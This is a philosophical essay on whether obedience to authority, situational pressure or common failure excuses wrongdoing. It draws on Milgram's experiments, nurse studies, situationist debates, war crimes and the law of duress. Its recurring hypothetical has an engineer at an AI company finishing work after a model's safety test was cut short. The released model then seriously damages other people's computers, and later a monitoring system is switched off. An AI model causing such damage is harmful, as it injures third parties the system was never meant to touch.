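It is hard to decide what counts as an adequate sign. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends the strict view that a layperson should never set her own reasons about a subject against an expert's judgement. He takes up the obvious difficulty of an expert who says something outrageous. If a layperson may drop an expert whenever he sounds wrong to her, she is back to relying on her own guesses, but if she may never do so, she would have to accept any absurdity from someone with the right qualifications.

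When an authority gives instructions rather than statements of fact, part of the difficulty goes away once we ask what the authority is an expert in. The experimenter could claim to know whether the shocks damaged tissue. But he had no special knowledge of whether it is acceptable to keep shocking a man who has demanded to be let out, and training in psychology would not have given it to him. A participant could defer to him completely about the electricity and still have good reason to stop.

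Dr Smith's order is harder to judge, because setting doses is a doctor's job. A nurse who had never heard of Astroten knew little that would let her question his dose. But the label contradicted him, and she had no way of knowing that he was a doctor, so there were two visible signs that the rule of thumb was failing. When the drug was Valium, the nurses also had their own knowledge of it, and almost none of them deferred. People using the rule sensibly would behave this way, but one small study with three changes in it can't establish that these nurses were doing so.

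Much of a manager's authority is a right to decide things, such as who works on what and when a product ships, and doesn't depend on knowing more than the employee does. An employee should usually respect such decisions even when she would have decided differently. But a manager's right to set the release date gives the employee no reason to believe the product will be safe by then.

### An engineer before a release

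Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company is connecting a new model to the company's products. She learns that the safety team tested the model for four days instead of the planned three weeks, and never tested it with internet access. She has built systems like this one for six years and thinks the test was inadequate. Her manager tells her that the safety team has signed off and that he needs her part by Friday. Nobody threatens her. She finishes the work, the company releases the model, and it seriously damages someone else's computers through behavior that a longer test would probably have revealed.

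The experiments suggest that most engineers in her place would probably finish the work, including many who would later say they would have refused. She did a supporting job while somebody else took the final decision, and Milgram's participants obeyed most readily in a similar position, when another person pressed the switch. Most of the students in Amsterdam left out a danger simply because an experimenter asked them to. We can't put a number on the prediction, because nobody has run the experiment with engineers and the rates in the experiments closest to employment range from 2 of 18 to 21 of 22.

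The overdose finding also applies to paid work, as a description of how she might have reasoned. Half of Hofling's obedient nurses assumed that the doctor must have had a good reason, and an engineer can easily assume the same of the safety team.

Much of what might excuse a participant at Yale does not apply to the employee. He had to decide within seconds about a machine he didn't understand, and he had nobody to ask. She understood the system and had until Friday to read the test report or ask the safety team why it had cut the test short. In this she is more like the nurses who knew Valium than the ones who had never heard of Astroten. No victim surprised her with a demand that forced her to choose on the spot, but that also means she never heard anyone ask her to stop.

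Her excuse therefore depends a good deal on what she did before Friday. Suppose she asked, and the head of testing mistakenly told her that an outside laboratory had spent a month on exactly the part the company had skipped. The head of testing had always been reliable and had blocked releases before. Strudler and Warren's kind of excuse then fits her well, because she checked the one thing that worried her and relied on people who knew more than she did about the results, so most of the blame belongs elsewhere.

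Now suppose the only answer she got was that the company could not move the date. She has learned about the company's priorities but nothing about the model. If she finishes the work anyway, she can't say she was deferring to expertise, because nobody offered her any. She may still deserve less blame than her manager, who had more power over the date. She may deserve even less if her visa depends on the job, or if she put her objection in writing and sent it to someone who could delay the release. Signing an open letter about AI safety that summer would not reduce her blame much, since the letter was not about this test.

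A third possibility is that she never asked because she suspected she would not like the answer. She would have had the same doubt as in the other two cases and an easy way to settle it, but would have finished the work without knowing whether the safety team had a good reason. Her ignorance would be real, but because she chose it, it would excuse her much less than the same ignorance would excuse a participant who had no one to ask.

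She may also have been wrong about the test. Engineers disagree about how much testing is enough, and someone who works on one part of a system may overestimate the risks she can see. If the short test was reasonable on the evidence available, finishing the work was permissible and she needs no excuse, even though the release went badly. Milgram's learner, by contrast, had plainly withdrawn his consent, and no further information about the shocks could have made it right to continue.

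## Whether situational pressure takes away the ability to refuse

An employee who follows an instruction she knows is wrong can't plead ignorance or misplaced trust, but she may still say that she was unable to refuse. If that is true, it is as good an excuse as there is, because nobody deserves blame for failing to do what she could not do. Some of Milgram's participants look like good candidates for this excuse, since they begged to stop while they kept pressing the switches.

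Philosophers call this ability normative competence, the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A small child may be unable to recognise these reasons, while a person with a severe compulsion may recognise them but be unable to act on them. Philosophers disagree about whether a fairly ordinary situation can impair a healthy adult in a similar way.

### Doris's challenge

John Doris thinks it can, and often does. In *Situation and Responsibility*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, he suggests that the hurried seminary students may not even have noticed the man slumped in the doorway. Milgram's participants plainly noticed the learner, but their wish to comply with the experimenter may have left them unable to act on what they knew. The argument runs roughly like this:

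1. A person is responsible for a wrong only if she was able to recognise the reasons against it and to act on them.
2. Slight features of a situation, often unnoticed, greatly affect whether people act on such reasons.
3. Someone whose conduct depends on such features has little ability to act on the reasons.
4. So people are often not responsible for the wrongs they do under these influences.

Much research supports step 2. *Moral Character, Moral Behavior* describes a 1969 experiment in which students filling in questionnaires heard a crash behind a curtain and a woman crying out in pain. Seventy per cent of those who were alone offered help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting beside an actor who ignored her. Warmke (2022), in *Responsibility and Situationism*, adds two odder cases. When an actor with his arm in a cast dropped a stack of books, 80 per cent of passers-by helped him,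 but only 16 per cent did when a lawnmower was running nearby. Shoppers were much more willing to change a dollar bill outside a shop selling cinnamon rolls or cookies than outside a clothes shop.

Doris also worries about self-knowledge. Nobody who stops to help outside a bakery mentions the smell as a reason, even if it influenced them. If people don't know what moves them, they hardly understand their own decisions and can't guard against influences they have never noticed.

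These findings do not fit together well enough to support the argument. The influences people fail to notice are things like smells and dimes, and the dime result did not hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Milgram's result is much more solid, but his participants knew that the experimenter was pressing them to go on, even if they may have underestimated how strongly he affected them. Most of the students who ignored the woman behind the curtain said they were unsure what had happened or had decided it wasn't serious. That mistake about the facts may excuse them even if they were fully able to help.

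David Brink gives the fullest reply to Doris in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity* (2013). On self-knowledge, he answers that people can be responsible without understanding their own psychology. That seems right in general. A man who is rude because he is hungry could still have been polite, even if he had not realised he was hungry. It would be different if the influence also removed his ability to notice that anything was wrong, as lack of oxygen can do to a pilot.

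### The extension to war crimes

In 2007 Doris and the philosopher Dominic Murphy applied these ideas to soldiers in their paper "From My Lai to Abu Ghraib". According to Brink, they think military training weakens inhibitions against violence, teaches recruits to defer to their superiors and makes the enemy seem less than human. Battle then adds noise, filth, exhaustion, grief for dead comrades and the feeling that responsibility belongs to the group. Doris and Murphy call the result "moral drift". They argue that it impairs normative competence so badly that we should presume wartime wrongdoers are excused unless there is reason to think otherwise, and that the excuse should usually be full.

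Doris and Murphy apply this well beyond the battlefield. In 1968 American soldiers killed at least 400 unarmed people at My Lai, in Vietnam, most of them women and children. The guards who abused and tortured detainees at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq in 2004 were not in combat. Doris and Murphy accept that an excuse gets harder to defend further from the fighting, but they think it can still be defended in a surprisingly wide range of cases.

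They would still have military courts punish the soldiers. This keeps people who commit atrocities from going free, but it is hard to defend. It is unclear why a soldier would deserve prison if he really could not help what he did, and if he does deserve it, he was not fully excused.

### Brink's reply

Brink holds that people are responsible for a wrong when they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. He summarises the connection with blame and punishment in a short formula:

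P ∝ D (= W × R)

Here P is the blame or punishment that fits the case, D is what the person deserves, W is how serious the wrong was, and R is how responsible the person was for it. A justification reduces W to zero, and a full excuse reduces R to zero. Either leaves nothing to punish, so Brink finds it extraordinary to combine a full excuse with a prison sentence.

A fair opportunity has two parts, normative competence and control over the situation. A person lacks control when, for example, a robber threatens to hurt her child unless she drives the getaway car. Brink thinks Milgram's participants clearly had control. The experimenter threatened nobody, and stopping was a perfectly acceptable alternative for a participant who wanted to avoid doing wrong.

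That leaves competence. Brink's main point is that responsibility must depend on having the ability to respond to moral reasons, rather than on using it properly. Anyone who does wrong has failed to use that ability properly, so if the failure were an excuse, nobody could be to blame.

Two in three participants obeyed fully in the baseline condition. This does not show that they were unable to refuse, just as a missed putt does not show that the golfer was unable to make it. So step 3 of Doris's argument does not follow from step 2, because a feature of the situation can affect whether people use an ability without taking the ability away.

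Brink also treats the participants' distress as a sign that they were able to refuse. A man who sweats and argues on the learner's behalf has recognised a reason to stop, which is half of that ability. But his distress does not show that he could act on that reason, since someone with a compulsion may be distressed precisely because he can't stop.

### Testing what people could have done

Brink judges whether people had an ability they did not use by what they would have done in slightly different circumstances. A golfer who misses a short putt could have made it if he regularly makes putts like it. One success would prove little, because bad golfers are sometimes lucky. The imagined circumstances should differ from the real ones only in modest, familiar ways, so it is irrelevant whether he would have made the putt if he had first become as good as Tiger Woods.

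We might ask whether an obedient participant would have stopped if he had known the learner, had more time, or been asked to justify the shocks. Brink finds evidence in Milgram's other versions of the experiment. Obedience fell when participants had to force the learner's hand onto the shock plate, when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and most of all when participants could choose the shock level themselves. Brink concludes that most of the people who obeyed could probably have refused.

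The obvious weakness is that nobody took part in more than one version, so the men who refused to force down the learner's hand were different men from those who obeyed in the baseline condition. Brink accepts this, and says that other people's behavior is provisional evidence of what a particular person would do, unless we have reason to think her abilities are unusual. But we have some reason to wonder about the people who obeyed. They failed to stop when others in the same version managed to, so perhaps they would have obeyed in any version.

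Most of those who obeyed in Milgram's baseline condition were evidently not people who would obey in all circumstances. If the same 40 people went through two versions of the experiment with no memory of the first, his results imply that 25 would obey fully in the baseline version, where the learner protests aloud, and only one would give the maximum shock when free to choose the level. Even if that person were one of the 25, the other 24 would have obeyed fully in one version and stopped short in the other. By the same reasoning, at least 21 of the 25 would have stopped after seeing two colleagues refuse, at least 19 if the learner had been a friend, and at least 13 if they had had to force his hand onto the shock plate. These numbers assume that Milgram's groups were alike, and chance could move each by roughly six to nine people, but the conclusion still holds for most of those who obeyed.

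A harder problem is deciding which circumstances to keep the same when we test whether someone could have refused. When participants chose the shock themselves, nobody was ordering them to raise it, so their choices don't show whether they could refuse an order. Similarly, we would not test whether a man could have lifted a heavy weight by taking most of it off the bar. Warmke reports that the philosopher Carolina Sartorio has raised this difficulty against Brink's whole approach. Learning that someone helps when he has plenty of time doesn't show whether hurry made him unable to help. But if we keep every detail the same, we just get the original result again. Sartorio says we need a principled way of choosing what to keep and what to change, and nobody seems to have found one that everyone accepts.

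The beetle experiments come closer to a fair test than free choice does. Assuming the groups in the first experiment were alike, about two-thirds of those who complied with the plain instruction would have refused if the experimenter had reminded them that the decision was theirs. The instruction and the apparent harm were the same in both groups, and a reminder seems unlikely to give anyone new powers of self-control. More plausibly, most people already had the ability to refuse, and the reminder prompted them to use it. The main reservation is that refusing to kill a beetle may be easier than refusing to continue an experiment after half an hour of taking part.

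### Revealing an ability or supplying one

In 2005 the philosopher Dana Nelkin wrote that Milgram's participants seem to act for bad reasons and "seem stuck doing so". Many people who watch the films of the experiment have the same impression, and Brink's test doesn't quite remove it. Most of the participants would have stopped if two colleagues had refused first, but it doesn't follow that they could have stopped alone.

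Piovarchy (2022), in *Situationism, capacities and culpability*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Brink. He criticises tests that rely on what people would have done in other circumstances. He proposes instead that we infer that a feature of the situation impeded people's capacities when this best explains a change in how they respond. On this basis, he argues that participants in many situationist experiments are mostly excused. So the drop in obedience that Brink reads as proof of an unused ability could show, on Piovarchy's approach, that something in the baseline condition impeded that ability.

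His proposal is sensible, but a lot depends on which explanation is best. If a shop halves the price of cake and sales double, the customers could still have walked past, but the lower price gave them more reason to buy. Likewise, the experimenter's presence may have made refusing more unpleasant without making anyone less able to refuse.

The participants who secretly gave the lowest shock while the experimenter was on the telephone had enough self-control to protect the learner repeatedly and to lie about it, but they avoided telling the experimenter no. If participants who obeyed to his face were like them, the obstacle was probably the confrontation. Confrontation can paralyse someone with a severe phobia, but most people merely find it very unpleasant, and there is no sign that the two-thirds of men who obeyed had such a phobia. This argument rests on a few people's conduct, so it is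 far from conclusive, but it makes "unwilling to face the confrontation" a better description than "unable".

Manuel Vargas (2013) takes the threat more seriously than Brink does. In *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, he argues that it is genuine but that we can largely meet it if we give up some familiar assumptions about agency. On his account, as Warmke explains it, the ability to respond to reasons depends on the person's circumstances. To find out whether a hurried student was able to help, we should look at how he behaves at other times when he is in a hurry. A person may therefore be perfectly competent at her desk but much less so in a meeting with an angry director.

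Milgram's experiments allow a rough test of this kind if we consider only the versions in which the experimenter stayed in the room and kept giving orders. The learner's first demand to be let out was an excellent moral reason to stop, and it prompted more refusals than anything else he said. His heart condition was another excellent reason, but it made hardly any difference. His distance from the participant made a considerable difference, although a man's pain matters just as much when he is in the next room. Participants could evidently respond to moral reasons with the experimenter present, but they did so erratically. Vargas's test therefore gives less support than Brink's for holding them fully responsible.

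McKenna and Warmke (2017), in *Does Situationism Threaten Free Will and Moral Responsibility?*, defend a view they call pessimistic realism. They are realists because they think ordinary adults generally remain free and responsible despite situational influences, and pessimists because the research shows people using their freedom rather badly. Writing alone, Warmke admits that if some irrelevant feature of a room made a person act badly nearly every time, insisting that she still had the ability to act well would start to sound unconvincing. He imagines someone secretly giving him a drug that makes him less attentive to other people for half an hour. He still has all his usual abilities in an ordinary sense, yet most of us would accept the drug as an excuse of some kind.

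The drug example suggests that Brink's distinction between ability and performance can't fully explain when someone is excused. The drugged person is excused partly because he did not know about the drug and had no chance to compensate for it. A participant in Milgram's laboratory at least knew that a man was pressing him to continue.

### What the heat of battle changes

Brink accepts that situations can sometimes damage competence, and he agrees with Doris and Murphy about what he calls hot combat, in which a soldier under fire may have only an instant to decide whether a figure in a doorway is armed. The soldier is exhausted and frightened, can hardly hear or see, and may be unable to tell a civilian from an attacker or to judge how much force is reasonable. Brink thinks this can support a full or partial excuse, depending on the case, but not for acts that are wrong on their face, such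 as torturing prisoners or deliberately killing people known to be civilians.

The excuse is weaker when fewer of the conditions that support it are present. Brink uses "warm combat" for cases like soldiers killing villagers in revenge for earlier casualties, and "cold combat" for cases like prison guards working away from the fighting. Doris and Murphy's evidence for excusing these people is mostly that moral drift is common in such places. But how people commonly behave there doesn't show that the guards at Abu Ghraib were unable to see that they were torturing someone, or unable to stop. Brink also thinks the argument puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a criminal defendant who admits the act and pleads an excuse normally has to show that he is entitled to it.

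Tivane (2026), in *When Soldiers Are Victims, but Real Victims Are Forgotten*, goes further than Brink and argues that soldiers show moral selectivity even in combat. This is the right sort of evidence, because if soldiers spare some people and kill others for reasons they can state, they are still making moral distinctions, however bad. Tivane also complains that Doris and Murphy focus on the killer's state of mind and lose sight of the people he killed. That is a fair complaint about emphasis, but it can't settle whether the soldier had an excuse, because a victim suffers just as much from a killer whose insanity excuses him.

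Talbert (2009), in *Situationism, normative competence, and responsibility for wartime behavior*, questions an assumption that Brink shares with Doris and Murphy. He argues that soldiers can be morally responsible for what they do even if their moral capacities are substantially impaired. One reason to think so is that blame often responds to the attitude a person's conduct expresses. A guard who humiliates a prisoner for fun treats him as someone who doesn't count, and the prisoner has grounds for resentment whether or not the guard could still see that.

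Basing blame on a person's attitude gives us some reason to blame the guard, but it fits Milgram's participants less well. Many of them argued on the learner's behalf while they shocked him, so they were not simply showing contempt for him. If we base blame on attitude alone, we also risk blaming people who never had a chance to develop a better one.

### Vranas and the excuses that remain

Peter Vranas, one of the harshest critics of the people who obeyed, argues in *The Indeterminacy Paradox* (2004) that most of Milgram's participants acted deplorably, meaning that they did something seriously blameworthy. He counts anyone who went to at least 225 volts, halfway along the row of switches, as obedient. About 80 per cent did so in the heart-condition version of the experiment, and about 80 per cent of participants were at least fairly sure that the shocks were real. He multiplies the two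 figures and concludes that about 64 per cent knowingly hurt a man who wanted to get out.

The multiplication assumes that obedient people believed in the shocks as often as everyone else, which Milgram's own figures contradict. Using his figures for the obedient lowers the result to about 59 per cent, or to below 40 per cent if we count only those who were fully convinced. Vranas can answer with his point that even a moderate chance of torturing someone is a good reason to stop, but that makes his claim partly about recklessness, which is usually less blameworthy than hurting someone knowingly.

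Vranas rejects the remaining excuses. Having little time to think doesn't excuse the participants, because people can act deplorably on the spur of the moment. The gradual increase in the shocks doesn't either, because the learner's demand at 150 volts gave everyone a natural place to stop. Even if participants felt bound by their agreement to take part, a duty not to torture someone outweighs a promise to help with a memory study. Their visible unwillingness is no excuse because, in Vranas's view, it makes them weak rather than vicious, and weak people can act deplorably too.

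Each of these replies is reasonable by itself, but a critic might still say that the pressures add up. Vranas answers by imagining that, unknown to the experimenter, the machine really did give the learner painful shocks. He hopes we will agree that obeying would then be deplorable despite all the pressures. Since participants could not have told the difference, he concludes that obeying was deplorable in the real experiment too.

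The example is a good reply to the thought that participants are less to blame because nobody was hurt. It is a much weaker reply to the thought that the combined pressures excuse them, because the pressures are the same in both cases. Someone who thinks the pressures excuse the participant in the real experiment will think they also excuse him in the imaginary one, though she might be more reluctant to say so when the learner is actually in pain.

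Vranas describes an experiment from about 1972 in which students at Florida State University saw a technician collapse, apparently electrocuted, with his hand still in the equipment. All but one helped, and about 71 per cent of the helpers did so directly by separating him from the equipment and wires, at some apparent risk to themselves. Vranas concludes that most people would act admirably in many situations and deplorably in many others, so it is a mistake to call them good or bad overall. The experiment also shows that ordinary people are able to help a stranger quickly, even at apparent risk to themselves. But no one in authority was telling the students to leave the technician there, so it can't show that they would have managed to help if ordered not to.

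Luck also affects whether a person does wrong. A man whom Milgram assigned to the free-choice version probably went home with little on his conscience, but he might have gone to 450 volts in the baseline condition. Warmke quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who accepts that nobody fully controls the situations he faces but holds that a person who freely decides to collaborate in wrongdoing is still to blame for it. This seems right about blame for the act. The man in the free-choice version has nothing to answer for, although he has no grounds for feeling superior.

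### Levy's separation of law from morality

Levy accepts more of Doris's challenge than Brink or Vranas does. He thinks situationism arguably removes moral responsibility, but he denies that it removes criminal responsibility. People normally assume that the state may punish people only for acts they are morally responsible for. Levy argues that this assumption is neither self-evident nor easy to justify, and that it ultimately rests on our sympathy with people who could not help what they did. Someone who has committed a serious crime is less eligible for that sympathy. So, in his view, a court may justly convict someone whose situation produced the motives for the crime, even if he is not morally responsible for it.

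Levy's view is more orderly than Doris and Murphy's combination of a full excuse and a sentence, because he explains how someone can be morally excused and still be punished. If punishment is permitted because we no longer sympathize with the offender, though, we might punish people for arousing horror rather than for deserving it. Levy can answer that the legal excuses already protect anyone whom we could not reasonably have expected to act better. But if we could reasonably have expected a person to act better, it is hard to see what more moral blame requires.

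His view also gives odd results when applied to the workplace. Much of the harm employees do is not a crime. A tester who leaves a dangerous result out of a safety report may have committed no offence, depending on where she works and who relied on the report. If she committed none, and her manager's pressure removed her moral responsibility, nobody could hold her to account legally or morally. Levy developed his separation of moral and legal responsibility for serious crimes, and it offers little help with lesser wrongs.

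### Doris's own standard

Brink explains that Doris prefers to base responsibility on endorsement rather than competence. On this theory, which began with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a person is responsible for an act when she endorses, or identifies with, the motive that produced it. The usual example is an addict who hates his craving. When he takes the drug, he acts against his own wishes, so in a sense the act is not really his. An addict who is glad to be one does not have this defence, because he endorses his craving.

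On this theory, whether Milgram's participants were responsible depends on why they obeyed. A man who despised himself for going on did not endorse his wish to please the experimenter, so he may be excused. But if the theory of engaged followership is correct, many participants continued because they believed in the research. They endorsed their motive, so a philosopher known for doubting responsibility would have to hold them responsible for acting on it, even though the laboratory had encouraged the belief. For Brink, it matters little which kind of participant was typical, because both kinds could have recognised the reasons to stop and acted on them.

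Doris's standard takes the participants' inner conflict seriously, but it seems to excuse too much. Most people who act against their better judgement dislike the motive that wins. A man who cheats on his wife and loathes himself for it has not endorsed his desire, but few people would excuse him. Brink also mentions Richard Herrin, who killed Bonnie Garland. Even if Herrin disapproved of his wish to kill her, he is responsible if he was competent and meant to do it.

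Doris tries to prevent such results by adding that a person can be responsible for a motive she dislikes if it is part of a larger plan or story that guides her life. Brink doubts that this helps, since a murder may not fit with the rest of the murderer's life. But Doris's addition does distinguish employees from experimental participants, whose hour at Yale was probably not part of any such plan. An engineer who has complained about every release for five years, and worked on all of them, has organised much of her life around the work, so on Doris's amended standard her complaints would do little to excuse her.

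### Ability in degrees

The evidence so far gives little support to the claim that Milgram's participants were unable to refuse. It better supports the claim that they found refusing hard. Whether that difficulty reduces their blame depends partly on whether the ability to refuse comes in degrees.

Brink thinks responsibility, the R in his formula, can range from none to full because people can be more or less sensitive to reasons. Moral blame does not need the fixed threshold that courts often need, and even a court can consider reduced ability in sentencing. It could also condemn what a soldier did without punishing him. McKenna and Warmke allow that a situation may narrow the range of reasons a person can respond to without taking her below the level responsibility requires. In that case she is still to blame, but it may be right to blame her less.

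If a person finds it hard to refuse only because she cares too little about others, that is no reason to blame her less. Milgram's results seem to include this kind of difficulty as well as some that should reduce blame. Participants who would have defied the experimenter for a friend but not for a stranger were held back partly by how little the stranger mattered to them, which is a poor ground for leniency. Participants who needed two colleagues to refuse first had a better excuse. The colleagues' refusal did not make the learner more important or his pain worse, so it probably helped by making refusal feel less awkward and uncertain. That awkwardness and uncertainty come from the pressure, and they are a reasonable ground for some mitigation.

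How far a situation reduces blame is a matter of judgement, but exhaustion, fear and having to decide at once clearly reduce it. All three are much stronger in battle than they were in Milgram's laboratory, and most office decisions involve little of any of them. One exception is an engineer at a frontier AI company who has been awake for twenty hours dealing with a failure when, at four in the morning, a director tells her to switch off the system that monitors a model so that the service can restart. If she does it, knowing that she shouldn't, her tiredness and the director's insistence are good reasons to blame her less. They don't excuse leaving the monitoring off for the rest of the week, because she will have slept by the following evening.

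## Whether common failure lowers what can fairly be expected

An employee who could have refused may still argue that, because most people comply, nobody could fairly have expected her to refuse. This is the second step of the excuse argument. Criminal law has a defence for people who could have refused but faced extreme pressure, so it is a useful guide to how much pressure lawyers have thought enough to excuse someone.

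### Duress and reasonable firmness

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a model criminal statute, and many American states have copied parts of it. Section 2.09, which Open Casebook's *Appendix* reprints, gives a defence of duress to a person who was coerced into committing an offence by the use or threat of "unlawful force" against him or someone else. The defence applies only if "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation" would have been unable to resist. A person loses the defence if he recklessly put himself where such coercion was likely, for example by joining a violent gang.

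The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* gives the example of a chiropractor who said he filed false medical claims because a gangster had threatened to kill him. If he was telling the truth, he had a strong case.

A supervisor's instruction normally falls well short of duress. "Leave that result out" contains no threat, and "leave it out or you're fired" threatens the employee's income rather than her body. Firing her might be illegal, but it would not be force. The law in the New York State Senate's *Duress* is narrower still, since it requires the force to be physical and any threat of it to be imminent.

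Milgram's participants would have had no defence either, because the experimenter threatened nobody. Hawaii, which adopted most of section 2.09, had a somewhat similar case. According to Hawaii State Legislature's *Duress*, a defendant charged with prostitution had not testified to any threat of force, accepted that a police officer had not blocked the exit, and had not tried to leave the hotel room. In 2007 an appeal court upheld the finding that this was not duress.

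An employee who fears dismissal might instead use the code's "choice of evils" rule, which isn't limited to threats of force. It justifies breaking a law to avoid a greater harm than the one the law aims to prevent. But a tester who misled safety reviewers would have to show that losing her job was a greater harm than those that honest safety reports are meant to prevent, and she would rarely succeed.

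These limits do not settle the moral question. A legislature has practical reasons to keep a defence narrow, such as how easily a defendant could invent a threat afterwards. In ordinary life, most people would blame a colleague with nothing at stake more than a single parent who feared losing her income. The reason duress excuses anyone at all matters more for the excuse argument.

Hawaii's official commentary gives a reason that sounds very like step 2, that criminal law should not punish people for doing what "most persons would do in similar circumstances". The Model Penal Code's commentary, quoted in the textbook section *Model Penal Code*, calls it hypocritical to hold a defendant to a standard that judges will not affirm they "should and could comply with". The word "should" is important because a judge might admit that she would probably have gone to 450 volts herself and still say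 that she should have stopped.

Australia's federal code relies less on how people commonly behave. The Australian Attorney-General's Department explains that the code replaced the older test of how a person of ordinary firmness might have reacted with a test of whether giving in to the threat was a reasonable response. This implies that people must sometimes endure the threatened harm rather than commit the offence, even if most people would give in.

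### Levy and the defence that everyone does it

Levy thinks we could not reasonably expect three groups of people to have acted better: those who, through no fault of their own, lacked knowledge, lacked control, or faced outside conditions that left them with too little incentive to obey the law. People under duress belong to the last group.

To see whether Milgram's participants belong there too, Levy imagines that the learner was a real volunteer who died from the shocks, and that a prosecutor has charged the participant with manslaughter. The participant tells her lawyer that she was afraid of disappointing a Yale expert and of losing her $4.50. Levy thinks neither fear comes close to excusing a killing. The lawyer's better option is what the philosopher Douglas Husak calls the "but-everyone-does-that" defence, which holds that a person deserves less blame if she behaved no worse than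 the accepted norm.

Levy denies that the commonness of a failure is a criminal excuse. He argues that a weakness most people share is still a weakness, and that because 35 per cent of Milgram's participants refused, we can reasonably expect the rest to have refused as well. The refusals alone do not show this, because some people can do things that others cannot, such as hold their breath for four minutes. But Levy needs to show only that most participants could have refused, and the lower obedience in other versions of the experiment supports that claim.

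The percentage of people who fail can't by itself settle what can fairly be expected of them. Suppose that on each of two roads, nine in ten drivers fail to stop for a child at a crossing. On one road, the brakes don't hold because black ice has formed without warning, while on the other, the drivers don't stop because they are late for work. Only the drivers on the ice have an excuse, although the failure rate is the same on both roads.

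Step 2 is mistaken because it leaves out why people fail. A high rate of compliance is evidence that something made refusing difficult or unattractive, but we need to know what it was before we can say whether it lowers what we may demand. Embarrassment and uncertainty, for example, justify some leniency, but having too little concern for a stranger does not.

### Reasonable as typical or as ideal

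Levy's phrase "reasonably expect" is again ambiguous, because "expect" can refer to a prediction or a demand. Legal scholars have long disputed whether a reasonable person is a typical one or a good one. Tobia's *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018) quotes the legal scholar Peter Westen's objection to the first view: "Average is not the same as right or appropriate."

The best-known judicial statement of that objection comes from a 1932 American case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few other tugs carried them. The court accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but added that a whole trade may lag behind. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) quotes the court's statement about some precautions that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".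 By the same reasoning, if every frontier AI company cut its safety tests to four days, that would not make four days enough.

To find out how ordinary people use the word "reasonable", Tobia compared their estimates of the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of various things. For example, they thought the average delay before a criminal trial was 17 weeks, the ideal was seven, and ten was reasonable. The reasonable amount fell between the other two for 17 of 20 everyday quantities, for 18 of the 20 when participants imagined themselves on a jury, and for 11 of 13 quantities taken from legal disputes. The average and the ideal had almost equal weight in predicting what participants imagining themselves as jurors would call reasonable on the everyday list, but the ideal had more weight on the legal list.

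In 2025 Tobia and colleagues repeated the study with 2,351 people in ten countries. In nine of them, the typical "reasonable" answer lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for at least 85 per cent of the 33 questions. In India, the figure was only 30 per cent. Counting ties makes the theory look better supported, and Lithuania's figure fell from 100 to 48.5 per cent without them, but the pattern is still fairly widespread. Most American law professors also seem to accept a mixture. In a survey of more than 600 of them, 84 per cent thought that what is customary should generally inform judgments of reasonableness, and 70 per cent said the same of what is good or fair.

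Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that ordinary people treat reasonableness as an intermediate standard rather than a demanding moral one. This gives the excuse argument some support, because if common behaviour counts towards what is reasonable, common obedience lowers the standard, though not as far as what most people do.

But the mixture works badly for Milgram's experiment. In the baseline condition with spoken protests, a good participant would have stopped at 150 volts at the latest, when the learner demanded to be let out, and a typical one went to 450. A standard halfway between them would be 300 volts. The learner had been screaming for some time by then, and few people would call it reasonable to go that far. Averaging makes sense for trial delays because some delay is unavoidable, but it makes much less sense once the learner has withdrawn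 the consent on which the experiment depended.

Some of the survey answers suggest that "reasonable" can also mean something like "forgivable". The typical Dutch participant thought that people tell seven lies a week, that the ideal number is none, and that two is reasonable. Participants probably did not mean that everyone is entitled to two lies. If people use the word this way, the studies give more support to reducing blame for common failings than to removing it.

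A standard that includes common behaviour also has to specify whether it means what people do or what jurors believe they do. Tobia points out that these can differ, and with obedience they differ greatly. The Polish adults whom Grzyb and Dolinski surveyed guessed that the average person would stop at 182 volts. If jurors used their own guesses, a participant's blame would depend partly on whether the jurors had read about Milgram.

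### Which people count as being in her position

Even someone who accepts a purely statistical standard has to say which people to count, because each person belongs to many groups and the rate of any behaviour can differ between them. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

In the baseline condition with spoken protests, 25 of 40 participants (62.5 per cent) obeyed fully. When two other teachers refused first, 4 of 40 (10 per cent) obeyed fully. Under a rule that excused anyone who did what most people in the same position do, the 25 would have an excuse and the four would not. But we could pool the two groups by describing the position more broadly, as that of a person whom an experimenter orders to shock a protesting man. Only 29 of the 80 obeyed fully, so under the same rule none of the 29 would have an excuse.

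Narrow descriptions cause trouble too. When Milgram used a second pair of actors in the version with the heart condition, 20 of 40 participants obeyed fully, compared with 26 of 40 with the first pair. Twenty is not a majority, so the rule would excuse the men who obeyed the first pair and condemn those who obeyed the second, even though the difference may well be due to chance. If we kept adding details until the description covered a participant's temperament, upbringing and mood that afternoon, it would fit only him. If he obeyed, the rate of compliance would be 100 per cent, and the rule could excuse any wrongdoing in the same way.

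The natural reply is to include the outside pressures and leave out the person's character. The law of duress does something similar. Under the Model Penal Code's commentary, a jury asking what a firm person "in his situation" would have done may consider facts such as the defendant's size, age and health, but not his temperament. This is sensible, but it rests on a moral judgment, because we think people should resist cowardice and we don't blame them for having heart disease. So we must decide which difficulties a person may fairly cite before we can count how many people would fail in the same situation.

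The same problem arises with employees. In Hofling's study 21 of 22 nurses prepared an overdose, but in the later one only 2 of 18 did, so a rule based on frequency would give a nurse a stronger excuse in the first study than in the second. Such a rule would also let employers create excuses for their staff. If a company hired only compliant people and dismissed anyone else, nearly everyone in its safety team would follow a harmful instruction, and each could cite the others as an excuse. It would be strange if the company's hiring policy made them less to blame.

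### What compliance reveals about character

Common failure does affect what we can infer about someone's character. We can work out how with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The numbers here are made up to illustrate the reasoning, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that 10 per cent of people are callous and the rest are decent, and that under pressure from an authority, 95 per cent of the callous and 60 per cent of the decent comply. The chance that someone who complied is callous is then:

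(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.095 / 0.635 ≈ 0.15

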